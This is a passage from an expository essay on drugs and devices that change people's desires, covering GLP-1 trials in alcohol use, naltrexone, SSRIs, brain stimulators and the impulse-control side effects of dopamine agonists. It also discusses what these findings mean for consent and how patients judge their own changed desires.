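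Semaglutide did better in a trial by Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*. They recruited 48 people who had a drinking problem but were not trying to cut down, and gave them low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. Before and near the end of treatment, participants came to a laboratory stocked with their preferred brand of alcohol. They could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less and reached lower breath alcohol levels, a medium to large effect. But the drug did not make them more willing to delay drinking for money.

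Their diaries showed a similar pattern. People on semaglutide drank on as many days as people on placebo, but had fewer drinks on those days, and their weekly craving scores fell further. Average drinks per calendar day, a registered secondary outcome, did not differ significantly. Like the woman who lost interest in her evening wine, the participants had not set out to drink less. Hendershot and colleagues point out that the reductions happened without any deliberate attempt, which is encouraging for public health but a problem for consent. The researchers do not report asking participants whether they were pleased.

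*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. It enrolled 108 adults with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. All could have therapy, and half received semaglutide at up to the full weight-loss dose for 26 weeks. The share of days on which participants drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo, a difference of 13.7 points after adjusting for drinking at the start. Both groups began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. The semaglutide group ended with about five and the placebo group with about nine.

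Craving fell by 9.2 points on the Penn scale with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. A blood test for phosphatidylethanol, which forms when people drink and remains for weeks, supported the diaries, at least for the difference between the groups. The level fell in the semaglutide group but on average did not change in the placebo group, even though the placebo patients reported drinking almost half as much as before. They may have underreported their drinking, or they may have cut down before the first blood sample, as people often do after signing up for a trial.

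Eighty-eight of the 108 participants completed the trial. Five of the 14 people who left the placebo group did so because they had got a semaglutide prescription elsewhere. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company that makes semaglutide, was one of five funders. Klausen and colleagues report that neither the funders nor the company took part in the design or analysis.

In July 2026, Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado published a trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 adults seeking treatment. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), after six weeks participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving. These ratings, the trial's primary outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. Average drinks per calendar day did not differ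 significantly either, according to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026). But the semaglutide group had fewer heavy drinking days and lower craving scores in daily life.

| Trial | Test with alcohol or alcohol cues | Craving in daily life | Drinking in daily life | Other substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, 127 people (2022) | Weaker brain response, no difference in rated craving | No significant difference | No significant difference in heavy drinking days | Drug-use score fell less than on placebo |
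| Semaglutide injection, 48 people (2025) | Less drunk in the laboratory, no difference in waiting | Lower | Fewer drinks per drinking day, no fewer drinking days | Fewer cigarettes (13 smokers) |
| Semaglutide injection, 108 people (2026) | Scans not yet reported | Lower | Fewer heavy drinking days | No difference in cigarettes (31 smokers) |
| Semaglutide tablets, 50 people (2026) | No difference in rated craving | Lower | Fewer heavy drinking days, no difference in drinks per calendar day | Fewer days of cannabis use (11 users) |

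The craving results are not as contradictory as they seem, because the two measures differ. A single rating is noisy, especially when people give it in a clinic, holding a glass, with no prospect of an ordinary evening's drinking. The Penn scale combines five questions and covers a week of real temptations. Schacht's team wondered whether one question was enough. Still, they chose that question in advance, and it is risky to trust a measure because it gave a favorable result.

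Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, compare GLP-1 drugs to a brake on escalation. That fits the drinking diaries, which show a clearer effect on how much people drink once they start than on whether they start. A patient who wants to give up alcohol altogether therefore has less reason for optimism than one who wants to stop after two glasses. No randomised trial has yet shown lasting abstinence with a GLP-1 drug.

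### Could nausea or weight loss explain the results?

Feeling sick puts people off drinking. In the *Lancet* trial, 57% of the semaglutide group reported nausea, compared with 7% on placebo, and 24% developed an aversion to some foods. If nausea explains the drop in drinking, semaglutide works more like disulfiram than its supporters suppose. That would greatly weaken Ryan and Savulescu's argument that semaglutide frees people from a desire, whereas disulfiram only makes drinking unpleasant.

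Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it was mostly temporary, while the effect on drinking lasted. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since people can stay wary of a drink that once made them ill. The researchers did not score the severity of nausea, so they could not check whether the sickest patients reduced their drinking most. In the tablet trial, side effects were about as common with semaglutide as with placebo, which is some further reason to doubt the nausea explanation. However, side effects that doctors judged definitely due to the medication were more common with semaglutide.

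Fullness is harder to rule out as an explanation. GLP-1 drugs slow the emptying of the stomach, and a full person may stop at two beers while wanting the first just as much. In Hendershot's laboratory, people on semaglutide seemed to slow down earlier in the session, which the researchers thought might reflect fullness. Their willingness to wait for money did not change, which also suggests fullness. But fullness less easily explains why people also reported less craving over the whole week, including when they were not drinking.

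In the *Lancet* trial, patients on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.40. Losing weight might have helped them drink less, perhaps by improving their sleep or confidence. The correlation was close to zero on placebo, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise because patients lost weight by giving up alcohol's calories. The most likely explanation may be that some people respond more strongly to the drug in both their eating and their drinking. Only three people on semaglutide lost less than 2.5 kg, too few to show whether the drug reduces drinking without weight loss.

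In the tablet trial, heavy drinking fell even though weight change over the eight weeks did not differ significantly between the groups. Weight loss is therefore probably not necessary for drinking to fall, although a trial of 50 people could have missed a modest difference in weight.

People's guesses about which treatment they were getting are a problem for all these results. Someone who feels no nausea and loses no weight may conclude that they are on placebo and become discouraged. In the tablet trial, the placebo group guessed correctly more often than the semaglutide group, and the researchers had no blood test for alcohol to check the self-reports against. Singh and Das recommend measuring nausea and comparing GLP-1 drugs with another treatment that causes similar weight loss, which would also help with the guessing problem.

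### Did the drugs weaken other desires?

The results for other substances are patchy. Semaglutide reduced smoking among 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial but not among 31 in the *Lancet* trial. The cannabis result comes from only 11 users, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Gao and colleagues cite evidence from a Swiss quit-smoking trial that dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, reduces drinking. The drug did not help people in that trial quit smoking. A drug that weakened all rewards should have affected both habits, so this suggests some selectivity.

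Cigarettes and cannabis are a poor test of the selectivity that matters for consent, because many users would be glad to want them less. It matters more whether the drugs weaken interest in music, friends, sex or work, but the trials mostly measured mood and quality of life. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores. In the *Lancet* trial, ratings of psychological health improved slightly more on semaglutide, but ratings of overall quality of life did not.

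Data from a much larger group of patients is also evidence against GLP-1 drugs dulling the reward system in general. *Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Mental Health* (Pierret and colleagues, 2025) pooled 80 randomised trials with more than 100,000 patients, most of whom had diabetes or obesity. It found no increase in psychiatric side effects or worsening of depressive symptoms with the drugs, and a small improvement in mental-health-related quality of life. *Liraglutide restores impaired associative learning in individuals with obesity* (Hanssen and colleagues, 2023) adds experimental evidence against general dulling. It found that people with obesity who had been poor at learning which cues predicted an outcome did better after a single dose of liraglutide.

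This is good evidence that GLP-1 drugs do not commonly make people depressed, but weaker evidence about blunting. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions scored from 0 to 3, and only one concerns loss of interest or pleasure. If 5% of patients lost interest in almost everything, moving from the lowest to the highest answer on that question, and nothing else changed, the group's average would rise by 0.15 points out of 27, which researchers would hardly notice.

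A simple count of people who became blunted would be more useful to the man with the cellar, but even that would need a large trial. If five of the 54 people on semaglutide in the *Lancet* trial had reported blunting, the observed rate would have been 9%, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 20%. If none had reported it, the true rate could still have been about 5%. These figures would also include people who would have lost interest in things without the drug.

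### Naltrexone and ordinary pleasures

Naltrexone, which doctors have prescribed for decades, has a modest effect on drinking. Klausen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which monthly injections prevented about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month compared with placebo, whereas the difference in their semaglutide trial works out at about four. Nobody has yet compared the two drugs directly, and the patients differed. Hendershot and colleagues' *Effects of naltrexone on alcohol self-administration and craving* (2017) pooled laboratory studies and found that the drug slightly reduced both drinking and craving.

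Naltrexone is probably less selective than its use for alcohol problems suggests, because the brain's own opioids also contribute to many other pleasures. Laboratory experiments partly support this. In *Sweet taste pleasantness is modulated by morphine and naltrexone* (2016), Eikemo and colleagues found that healthy men rated the sweetest of several sugar solutions as less pleasant after naltrexone and more pleasant after morphine. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (2017), Mallik, Chanda and Levitin found that a small group of volunteers had weaker emotional reactions to both happy and sad music after taking naltrexone.

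Patients who take naltrexone for months seem to fare better. In a Russian trial, Krupitsky and colleagues (2016) compared a naltrexone implant, naltrexone tablets and placebo in 306 people with opioid dependence. Anhedonia was high at the start, as it often is after people stop using heroin. It returned to normal within a couple of months among those who stayed in treatment, with no significant difference between the groups. O'Brien and colleagues (2011) asked people who had taken monthly naltrexone for alcohol dependence, many of them for years, how much pleasure they got from various activities. The patients rated drinking well below sex, exercise and other everyday pleasures.

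That is the pattern a selective drug would produce, but O'Brien's study had no placebo group, and anyone who found life less enjoyable on naltrexone had probably stopped taking it. The second problem also applies in part to the Russian trial, where many patients dropped out. Patients may also adapt to the drug, or the loss of pleasure may be real but too small for a clinical questionnaire to detect. For example, most people trying to stay off heroin would not be troubled if a sugar solution tasted slightly less pleasant.

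### SSRIs, feedback and moral judgement

Depression itself takes away interest and pleasure, so it is hard to separate the effects of SSRIs from those of the illness. Langley and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, avoided this problem by studying people who were not depressed. For at least three weeks, 66 volunteers took either placebo or escitalopram, a common SSRI, and then did a long series of tests.

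In one of these, participants chose repeatedly between two options. One paid off four times in five and the other once in five. Nobody told them which was better, and at some point the odds switched. Langley and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices. Models of this kind assume that a person keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually, but not always, picks the higher. In a simple version:

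probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (value of A − value of B)))

Here s is the person's sensitivity to reinforcement, or how strongly the values they have learned affect their choices. Suppose someone has correctly learned that A is worth 0.8 and B 0.2. With s at 5, they choose A about 95% of the time. With s at 2, they choose it about 77% of the time, even though they know the values just as well.

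Volunteers on escitalopram had lower sensitivity on this test and on another. Their attention and memory were no worse, so drowsiness is not a good explanation. The lower sensitivity could be a small laboratory version of the blunting that many SSRI users describe. But the volunteers reported few differences in how they felt, apart from more difficulty reaching orgasm. How people choose between shapes on a screen is also weak evidence of how much they care about their children.

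SSRIs can also affect moral judgement. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, another SSRI, and on other occasions a placebo or a drug that acts on a different chemical messenger. They then asked the volunteers about dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a train to save five others. On citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was vivid and personal. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

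Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin makes people more reluctant to harm others, since rejecting an offer costs the other player money. The drug may instead have made people more willing to put up with unfairness. Either way, a patient who agreed to treatment for low mood would probably not have expected it to affect how they weigh one life against five. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens in treatment, because a single dose can have different effects from a tablet taken every day for months.

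Tang and colleagues (2009) followed patients for longer in *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*. They studied 240 people with depression who received placebo, cognitive therapy or paroxetine, which is also an SSRI, and measured their neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings) and extraversion. Patients on placebo became much less depressed, but their personality scores barely changed. Patients on paroxetine changed nearly seven times as much in neuroticism and three and a half times as much in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

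Kramer's patient Tess became confident and sociable on Prozac, and this may therefore have been a real effect of the drug that went beyond her recovery from depression. The effect was unselective, and she was delighted with it. Selectivity is valuable to patients mainly because it makes a treatment's results predictable. Patients may welcome a broad change, but they can consent to it only if someone tells them it could happen.

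### Goals, projects and years

Most of these experiments measured responses that last only hours or weeks. People also have aims that organise their lives, such as raising a child well, finishing a book or keeping up a friendship, and these can survive a loss of appetite or slowly weaken because of it. The two Copenhagen trials recorded drinking, craving, weight, blood chemistry, other drug use and quality of life. Their listed outcomes include no measure of value priorities, the relative importance a person gives to things like achievement, security or care for others.

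The trials also did not last long enough to show what happens to such aims. The semaglutide trials ran for 8 to 26 weeks. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a 2026 review, lists further trials with planned follow-up of 8 to 39 weeks. The man with the cellar might take his drug for twenty years. In the first six months, he would probably still see the friends he made through wine. If he drifted away from them, it would be because, on many small occasions, he no longer felt like joining them.

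A trial could look for this kind of loss by asking people, before the first dose, to name a few activities and relationships they would be sorry to lose interest in, then asking about the same ones every year. It would have to be bigger than the alcohol trials so far. If 2% of people on placebo and 9% on the drug lost interest in something they had named, the trial would need about 165 people per group, before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly three times the size of the *Lancet* trial.

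## What surveys and interviews show about how users judge their changed desires

The alcohol trials recorded how much people drank and craved, but little about whether they were glad of the change. Most evidence on that comes from surveys and interviews. People are usually pleased to lose a craving they hated, but opinions are more divided when a treatment also weakens something they enjoyed.

Many people already wish some of their desires were different. In an Angus Reid survey, 61% of Americans wished they had fewer food cravings or none, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. But most wanted control over their cravings, not necessarily an end to them. One respondent thought that life without cravings would be better "but also kinda sad". People are warier of changes to their character. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) found that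 young people were much less willing to take a pill to improve traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than to improve their alertness.

### What GLP-1 users notice

Most surveys of GLP-1 users rely on volunteers. *Patient-Reported Changes in Alcohol Use Following GLP-1 Initiation* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) used a better sample, drawn from a standing panel of American adults that RAND recruits by probability sampling and provides with internet access. Of the 2,857 panel members invited, 2,009 completed the survey. Of these, 368 were current or former GLP-1 users, and 242 of the 368 were drinking alcohol when they started the drug.

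Among those drinkers, 44.2% said they drank less in the first three months, 52.6% noticed no change and 3.3% said they drank more (Gray, 2026, *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*). Because the sample was small, the true share who would report drinking less could be from about 38% to 50%. Among people who screened positive for unhealthy drinking, 54.1% said they drank less.

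That last comparison may understate how much more often heavy drinkers cut back, because the screening question covered heavy drinking in the year before the survey, not the year before treatment. A heavy drinker who started the injections two years ago and cut down at once could have screened negative. All the answers also depend on memory.

Only 9.7% of the whole sample had heard that the drugs might reduce the urge to drink, whereas 79.3% knew about weight loss. If awareness was also low among users when they started, few of them cut down because they expected to, and most, like the woman who lost interest in her evening wine, could not have approved of the change in advance.

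Not everyone who drinks less on GLP-1 drugs is glad about it. *Exploring the Potential Impact of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists on Substance Use*, an analysis of social media comments, found that many people were hopeful about the effect on their drinking, but others were frustrated that they could no longer enjoy even a small amount of alcohol. One user told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that she no longer liked the flavour of alcohol and that "the pleasure of drinking is gone". She had also stopped shopping compulsively, a habit in which she used to find the hunt "really delicious".

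*Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* offers a way to interpret such remarks. A patient who finds food less enjoyable while eating it has probably lost some liking, whereas one who says that food no longer tempts her has lost some wanting. By that interpretation, the shopper had lost her liking for alcohol. Her shopping is harder to classify because she had enjoyed the wanting itself, so a drug that reduced only wanting could still take away that pleasure.

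In a survey by the research company Morning Consult (2025), current users reported more impulse shopping while on the drugs, especially those who had become more confident. Forty per cent felt much more confident and another 25% felt a little more confident. The extra shopping may be because people who have lost weight need new clothes and enjoy buying them, but it would be surprising if the drugs commonly weakened every desire.

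Some users describe a general loss of interest. *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing* (Bennett, 2026) reports that some feel flat or joyless, and *The Ozempic personality, or how extreme thinness kills pleasure* (Escutia Román, 2026) describes people discussing the problem online, including one who felt robbed of their usual optimism. Neither article can show how common this is, since people with a complaint have more reason to post about it. Findings also depend on the source. According to the review *Beyond Weight Loss*, people in interview studies tended to report better mood and self-esteem, while accounts on Reddit, YouTube and TikTok were mixed.

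### "Food noise" and feeling normal

Users often say that GLP-1 drugs have quieted their "food noise", meaning constant thoughts about food. *Patient Experiences With GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports interviews with 30 people, seven of whom had stopped treatment. Reduced food noise or appetite was one of the main themes, and patients were willing to tolerate substantial side effects. In *Patient experiences with liraglutide for obesity and binge eating disorder*, people taking liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, described fewer thoughts about food and feeling calm and content after meals. They still took some pleasure in eating, and some seem to have become easier to satisfy.

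*Beyond the prescription* (Jensen, Gualano and colleagues, 2025) drew on research with users in Brazil, Denmark, Japan and the United States, many of whom were overjoyed to feel "normal". A Danish user who was now free from thinking about food supposed that this was "how ordinary people feel". She was judging her new appetite against what she imagined other people's to be like, not against an earlier self. Similarly, Kramer's patient Tess felt most herself in a state she had never known before Prozac.

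It is often unclear whether such users approve of the changed desire or of its effects. An American told the researchers that people treated her differently now that she was thinner, and that this felt good. Another credited the drug with a pay rise, because losing weight had given them the confidence to ask for one. Both might have been just as happy with a drug that removed the weight without changing their appetite. A survey that measures only satisfaction with treatment can't separate approval of the changed desire from approval of being thinner or of how other people respond.

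Users' judgments can also change. One Danish user said she felt awful, wasn't losing weight and would stop taking the drug, then asked for a higher dose at her next appointment. Jensen and colleagues had earlier found that the joy of losing weight after stomach surgery was sometimes short-lived, partly because others began treating patients better and patients realized how little people had valued them before. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helps fund the Danish centre that employs Jensen but had no role in the research.

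In *Food unease*, the philosopher Michael Greer (2026) doubts that users' own words neutrally describe what has happened to them. She examines master narratives, the shared cultural stories that people use to make sense of their lives, and identifies four about weight-loss drugs: that they are miraculous, that they will end the kinds of eating that make people fat, that they make losing weight simple, and that they silence the food noise from which fat people supposedly suffer. She points out that food noise has no agreed medical definition that separates it from ordinary hunger, so someone who hears the term everywhere may come to experience a normal appetite as a symptom. Greer calls the resulting discomfort "food unease" and thinks it can affect fat people who never take the drugs.

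If she is right, some of the relief users report is from a problem the publicity helped create. Her paper is a conceptual argument, so it cannot show how often this happens. The Danish user's account suggests that publicity is not the whole explanation, because she was comparing two states she had lived in, one crowded with thoughts of food and one free of them. The stories may have more influence on whether she calls the first an illness and the second normal. Greer also reports that some users no longer want to eat or cook and struggle with the effect on their social lives. The enthusiastic stories leave this out.

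### Antidepressants and the real self

Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, surveyed 669 patients taking antidepressants for depression. About 46% reported some emotional blunting, and they were split roughly evenly between those who saw it as good and those who saw it as bad. Feeling less can be a relief after months of despair or panic.

The drugs may not account for all of the 46% who felt blunted, because depression can also cause blunting, and in this survey the more depressed patients tended to be more blunted. Without a comparable untreated group, we can't tell how many would have felt blunted anyway. The figure also covers antidepressants in general, not only SSRIs, and two of the four authors worked for Servier, which sells a different kind of antidepressant.

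Read, Cartwright and Gibson (2014) found higher numbers in an online survey of 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants: 60% had felt emotionally numb, 52% had felt unlike themselves and 39% had cared less about other people. The participants were volunteers, and the figures include mild effects. But when the same team analysed what they wrote about antidepressants in their lives, 54% of the answers were positive, 28% mixed and 16% negative. Some people must therefore have felt numb and still been glad of the drug.

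The sociologist David Karp, who had taken antidepressants for many years himself, interviewed 50 people for *Is It Me or My Meds?* (2006). Some felt that a drug had given them back the person they were before they became ill. Others worried that the drug was hiding that person, or found that they could no longer tell which feelings were their own. People who had been depressed since childhood had no healthy adult self to compare with how they felt on medication.

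When patients say that a drug has made them more themselves, they may mostly be expressing approval of the change. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people about characters who had changed. Participants were more likely to say that a change had revealed someone's true self if they thought it was a change for the better, and liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes those were. The participants were judging strangers, but if people judge themselves in the same way, "this is the real me" adds little to "I am glad I changed" and is not independent evidence of whether the drug produced the gladness.

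### Living with a stimulator

People can object to what a brain stimulator has done to them even while it is acting on their brains. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, interviewed 29 patients in Paris before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better and their quality of life improved, but their social adjustment did not. About two thirds said they felt strange or no longer quite themselves. Many couples had conflicts, and some patients lost interest in their work.

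Stimulation may not have caused all of this. Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine medication after the operation, which can itself cause apathy. Fighting the disease had also given some patients a purpose, and a spouse who had been a carer for years may find it hard to live with someone who no longer needs one. Comparing these patients with others who had recovered as much without surgery would help separate these causes, but few people with advanced Parkinson's disease improve that much without it.

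Patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder gave happier accounts. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 of them in the Netherlands for two papers published in 2015 and 2017. Many said they were more confident, brooded less and were more direct with other people. Some felt more like themselves, while others felt they had become someone different. It is hard to distinguish a change in personality from recovery in these patients, because many had lived with the disorder's influence since they were young. They had also wanted to lose their compulsions, whereas the Parkinson's patients had sought help with movement, not a change in motivation.

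### How other people judge users

Other people's opinions affect whether someone seeks treatment and how they talk about it afterwards. In *The effect of GLP-1 receptor agonist use on negative evaluations of women with higher and lower body weight* (Post and Persky, 2024), participants read about a woman who had lost weight. They judged her more harshly if she had used a GLP-1 drug than if she had relied on diet and exercise, whether she had started out heavier or lighter. This seems to be partly because people see the drug as a shortcut.

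Vartanian and Fardouly had found much the same for stomach surgery in *The stigma of obesity surgery* (2013). Participants first gave their impressions of a woman from a picture, and then learned how she had lost weight. Those who heard she had had surgery came to see her as lazier and less competent than did those who heard she had dieted. Brief descriptions of strangers are a poor guide to how people treat a sister or a friend, but they isolate the effect of the weight-loss method, which is rarely possible in real life.

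The participants in effect reversed Aristotle's ranking, giving more credit for resisting temptation than for not feeling it. A user who expects this reaction has a reason to keep the drug secret. Secrecy is risky if the drug changes more than appetite. A husband who doesn't know his wife is taking semaglutide is less likely to connect the drug with her decision to give up the choir. Stigma can also distort what users tell researchers. Someone whose friends call the drug cheating may defend it with more enthusiasm than they feel, or dwell on how hard it has been.

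### When the treatment has changed the judge

If an SSRI has made a composer care less about music, the same indifference will lead her to tell a researcher that she doesn't mind. But some patients do notice blunting and object to it. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* describes three people taking the drug, including one who developed what they called "the mehs". This patient no longer enjoyed the active time with their children that they had worked so hard for, and told their doctor, who lowered the dose and added an antidepressant. The patient still wanted the enjoyment they had lost, and someone who had stopped wanting it might never have mentioned the change.

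Many surveys also miss people who have stopped treatment. Suppose 100 people start a drug, 40 stop within a year, and 54 of the remaining 60 approve of their changed desires. A survey of current users would find 90% approval, but the figure for everyone who started could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on what the other 40 thought. Researchers can't assume that everyone who stopped was unhappy, because people also stop when they lose their insurance or can't find a pharmacy with stock.

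Former users are also useful because most of them are no longer under the drug's influence. *Association of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonist Prescriptions and Alcohol Consumption* used data from a large US health study. People with a current prescription had modestly lower scores on a short drinking questionnaire than a matched group, while the difference for people with a past prescription was not statistically significant. This would fit a return of the desire for alcohol after treatment, in which case former users could compare the two states while off the drug. But the researchers did not follow the same people over time, and they call a rebound speculative.

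When researchers follow the same people over time, participants don't have to remember how they felt a year ago. Dolan (2026), in *GLP-1 drugs linked to reduced alcohol use and healthier eating*, reports on 135 patients in Spain whom researchers tracked through nearly a year of routine treatment. The patients drank less and felt calm and peaceful more often, but broad measures of their mental health did not improve. The study had no untreated group, so the drug may not have caused all of these changes.

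Changing the treatment can show whether a patient had lost something without fully realising it. Fagiolini and colleagues (2021) switched about 150 patients who felt emotionally blunted on an SSRI or a similar drug to vortioxetine, another antidepressant. Eight weeks later, half said they no longer felt blunted. The maker of vortioxetine sponsored the study and everyone knew what they were taking, so hope may explain part of the result. In a stronger study, researchers would ask people what they value before treatment, during it and after a pause, without telling them when the pause began. This is fairly easy to arrange with a brain stimulator, though patients can often tell from their symptoms when it is off. It is harder with semaglutide, because the drug takes weeks to leave the body and patients would soon notice their hunger returning.

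Relatives can judge a patient's changes without having had the drug or operation themselves. Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked Parkinson's patients and their caregivers about personality a year after the patients received brain stimulators. Six of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, compared with 10 of 23 caregivers. Some patients may not have noticed a change. But caregivers have their own interests, and a wife might describe her husband's new independence as a change for the worse. The disagreement is easier to interpret if researchers asked patients and caregivers before surgery which changes they would mind.

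## Case reports of desires that changed unasked or were disputed

Surveys can only detect changes that researchers think to ask about. In the late 1990s, few doctors thought to ask people with Parkinson's disease whether they had taken up gambling. Some patients had, because they were taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Parkinson's disease kills the cells that supply dopamine for movement, and the drugs make up for part of the loss. They also act on the reward system, where dopamine drives wanting. Doctors also prescribe them for restless legs syndrome, a strong urge to move the legs that often disrupts sleep.

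### New urges from a tablet

The BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* (2025) describes Claire, who took the dopamine agonist ropinirole for restless legs that began in pregnancy. She did very well on it for about a year, then began having sexual urges unlike any she had known. Although she had a partner, she went out in the early hours to look for men and exposed herself to strangers. It took her years to connect the urges with the drug. The urges disappeared almost immediately when she stopped taking it. She was one of 20 women who told the BBC that dopamine agonists had ruined their lives. One had run up debts of more than £150,000, and all said their doctors had not warned them.

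Medical journals had been reporting the link since about 2000. In 2003, Driver-Dunckley, Samanta and Stacy searched a year's records of 1,884 Parkinson's patients and found nine pathological gamblers. That year, an internal report at GSK, ropinirole's manufacturer, described two men with Parkinson's disease. One, aged 63, had sexually assaulted a seven-year-old girl and gone to prison. His sex drive had risen from the start of treatment, and the problem went away after his dose came down. The other, aged 45, had exposed himself uncontrollably. His sex drive had already increased before he took ropinirole, but his urges grew stronger on it. GSK told the BBC that it had shared these findings with health authorities.

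GSK first put a warning in its product literature in March 2007. That year the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised doctors to warn everyone taking dopamine drugs. In 2008 a Minnesota jury awarded $8.2 million to a man who had gambled compulsively on pramipexole, another dopamine agonist. Four British Parkinson's patients brought a class action against GSK in 2011, complaining that it had waited seven years after the first studies to warn anyone. GSK settled and denied liability. A French court awarded damages to a father of two who said ropinirole had given him compulsive homosexual urges.

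Leigh Day, a law firm that represents patients, describes a more recent settlement for Janet, a probation officer. Her GP prescribed ropinirole for restless legs in 2015 without warning her about impulsive behaviour. Seven months later she began to overspend, and the ordeal lasted three years. Her complaint, like the class action, was largely about the missing warning. A clear leaflet would have weakened both claims, but the urges might have been just as strong.

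Warnings still don't reach everyone. Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson’s* cites a 2025 audit in which one in four people on dopamine drugs had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the previous year. Some of their doctors may have raised the subject without noting it. After the BBC's reporting, the MHRA said it would describe these side effects in leaflets as "common" instead of "rare" and review the warnings for eight dopamine agonists.

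### How common the urges turned out to be

The nine gamblers of 2003 made up about 0.5% of the patients in the records. In the DOMINION study, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients directly and found that 13.6% had an impulse control disorder, meaning a serious problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating. Five per cent had a gambling problem, ten times the earlier figure. The later study used a broader definition of problem gambling, but the main reason for the difference is probably that patients seldom mention these problems unless asked and doctors seldom write them down.

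Other studies give much higher figures, partly because they count cases over a longer period. DOMINION recorded who had a disorder around the time of the assessment. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients and estimated that about 46% developed at least one such behaviour within five years, including people who later recovered. *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson’s disease* found that 46.8% did so over four years, but also found these behaviours in 17.9% of a comparison group without the disease. Roughly two fifths of the patients' cases might therefore have occurred anyway.

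Counting milder behaviours also raises the totals. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour. Binge eating was the most common, at 23.2%. Only 4.2% reported pathological gambling, the problem that first drew attention to the drugs.

Parkinson's disease alone does not seem to cause the urges. *Assessing impulse control behaviors in early Parkinson’s disease* screened patients soon after diagnosis, before they had started dopamine treatment, and 20.6% screened positive for impulse control behaviors, compared with 18.9% of people without the disease. The gap is much wider later in the disease. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found these disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of the comparison group, and the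 risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found impulse control problems in 15.4% of Luxembourg patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them.

Nobody assigned these patients to their drugs at random. The Spanish patients with new urges were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, so in many cases the drug may strengthen an existing tendency. But the link with dose, and the recoveries when people stop taking the drugs, leave little doubt that the drugs are a cause. The BBC cites an estimate from NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England, that 6% to 17% of people who take these drugs for restless legs develop such urges.

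### Why patients did not report the change

Valerie Voon, a neuropsychiatrist at Cambridge, told the BBC that people keep quiet out of shame and because they don't realise a medicine is involved. The medicine's role is easy to miss because a wish to place a bet feels like a reason to place it, whereas a tremor feels like something that happens to a person. Someone who starts gambling at 55 can explain it by boredom, a lucky first win or a weakness they hadn't known about. The urges can also start months after the medicine does, which makes the cause harder to guess. Claire had taken her tablets for about a year before the urges came, and Janet for seven months.

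Sue, who lost £80,000 gambling, said she hadn't known at the time that it was "no fault of my own". She thought the desire was her own and blamed herself for it. Sarah, who sold videos of sex acts online and ran up £30,000 of shopping debt, said she knew the behaviour wasn't her but could not control it. She resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns the craving he acts on, but a person can disown a desire without knowing where it came from.

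Patients' silence is only part of the explanation. Sue says she mentioned her recent gambling when a doctor prescribed her a second dopamine agonist, and that she still got no warning. Long use of these drugs can also aggravate restless legs. Raising the dose in response looks like ordinary care, but it can strengthen the urges.

Leaflets may not help people recognise what is happening. The current one for ropinirole mentions changes in sexual interest five times, almost always as an increase or an excess. A woman who had read that her libido might rise could easily not connect the warning with a new wish to undress in front of strangers. Voon wants doctors to warn specifically about risky sexual behaviour and to screen for it. Screening seems more important, since a patient who thinks the desire is her own has no reason to reread the leaflet.

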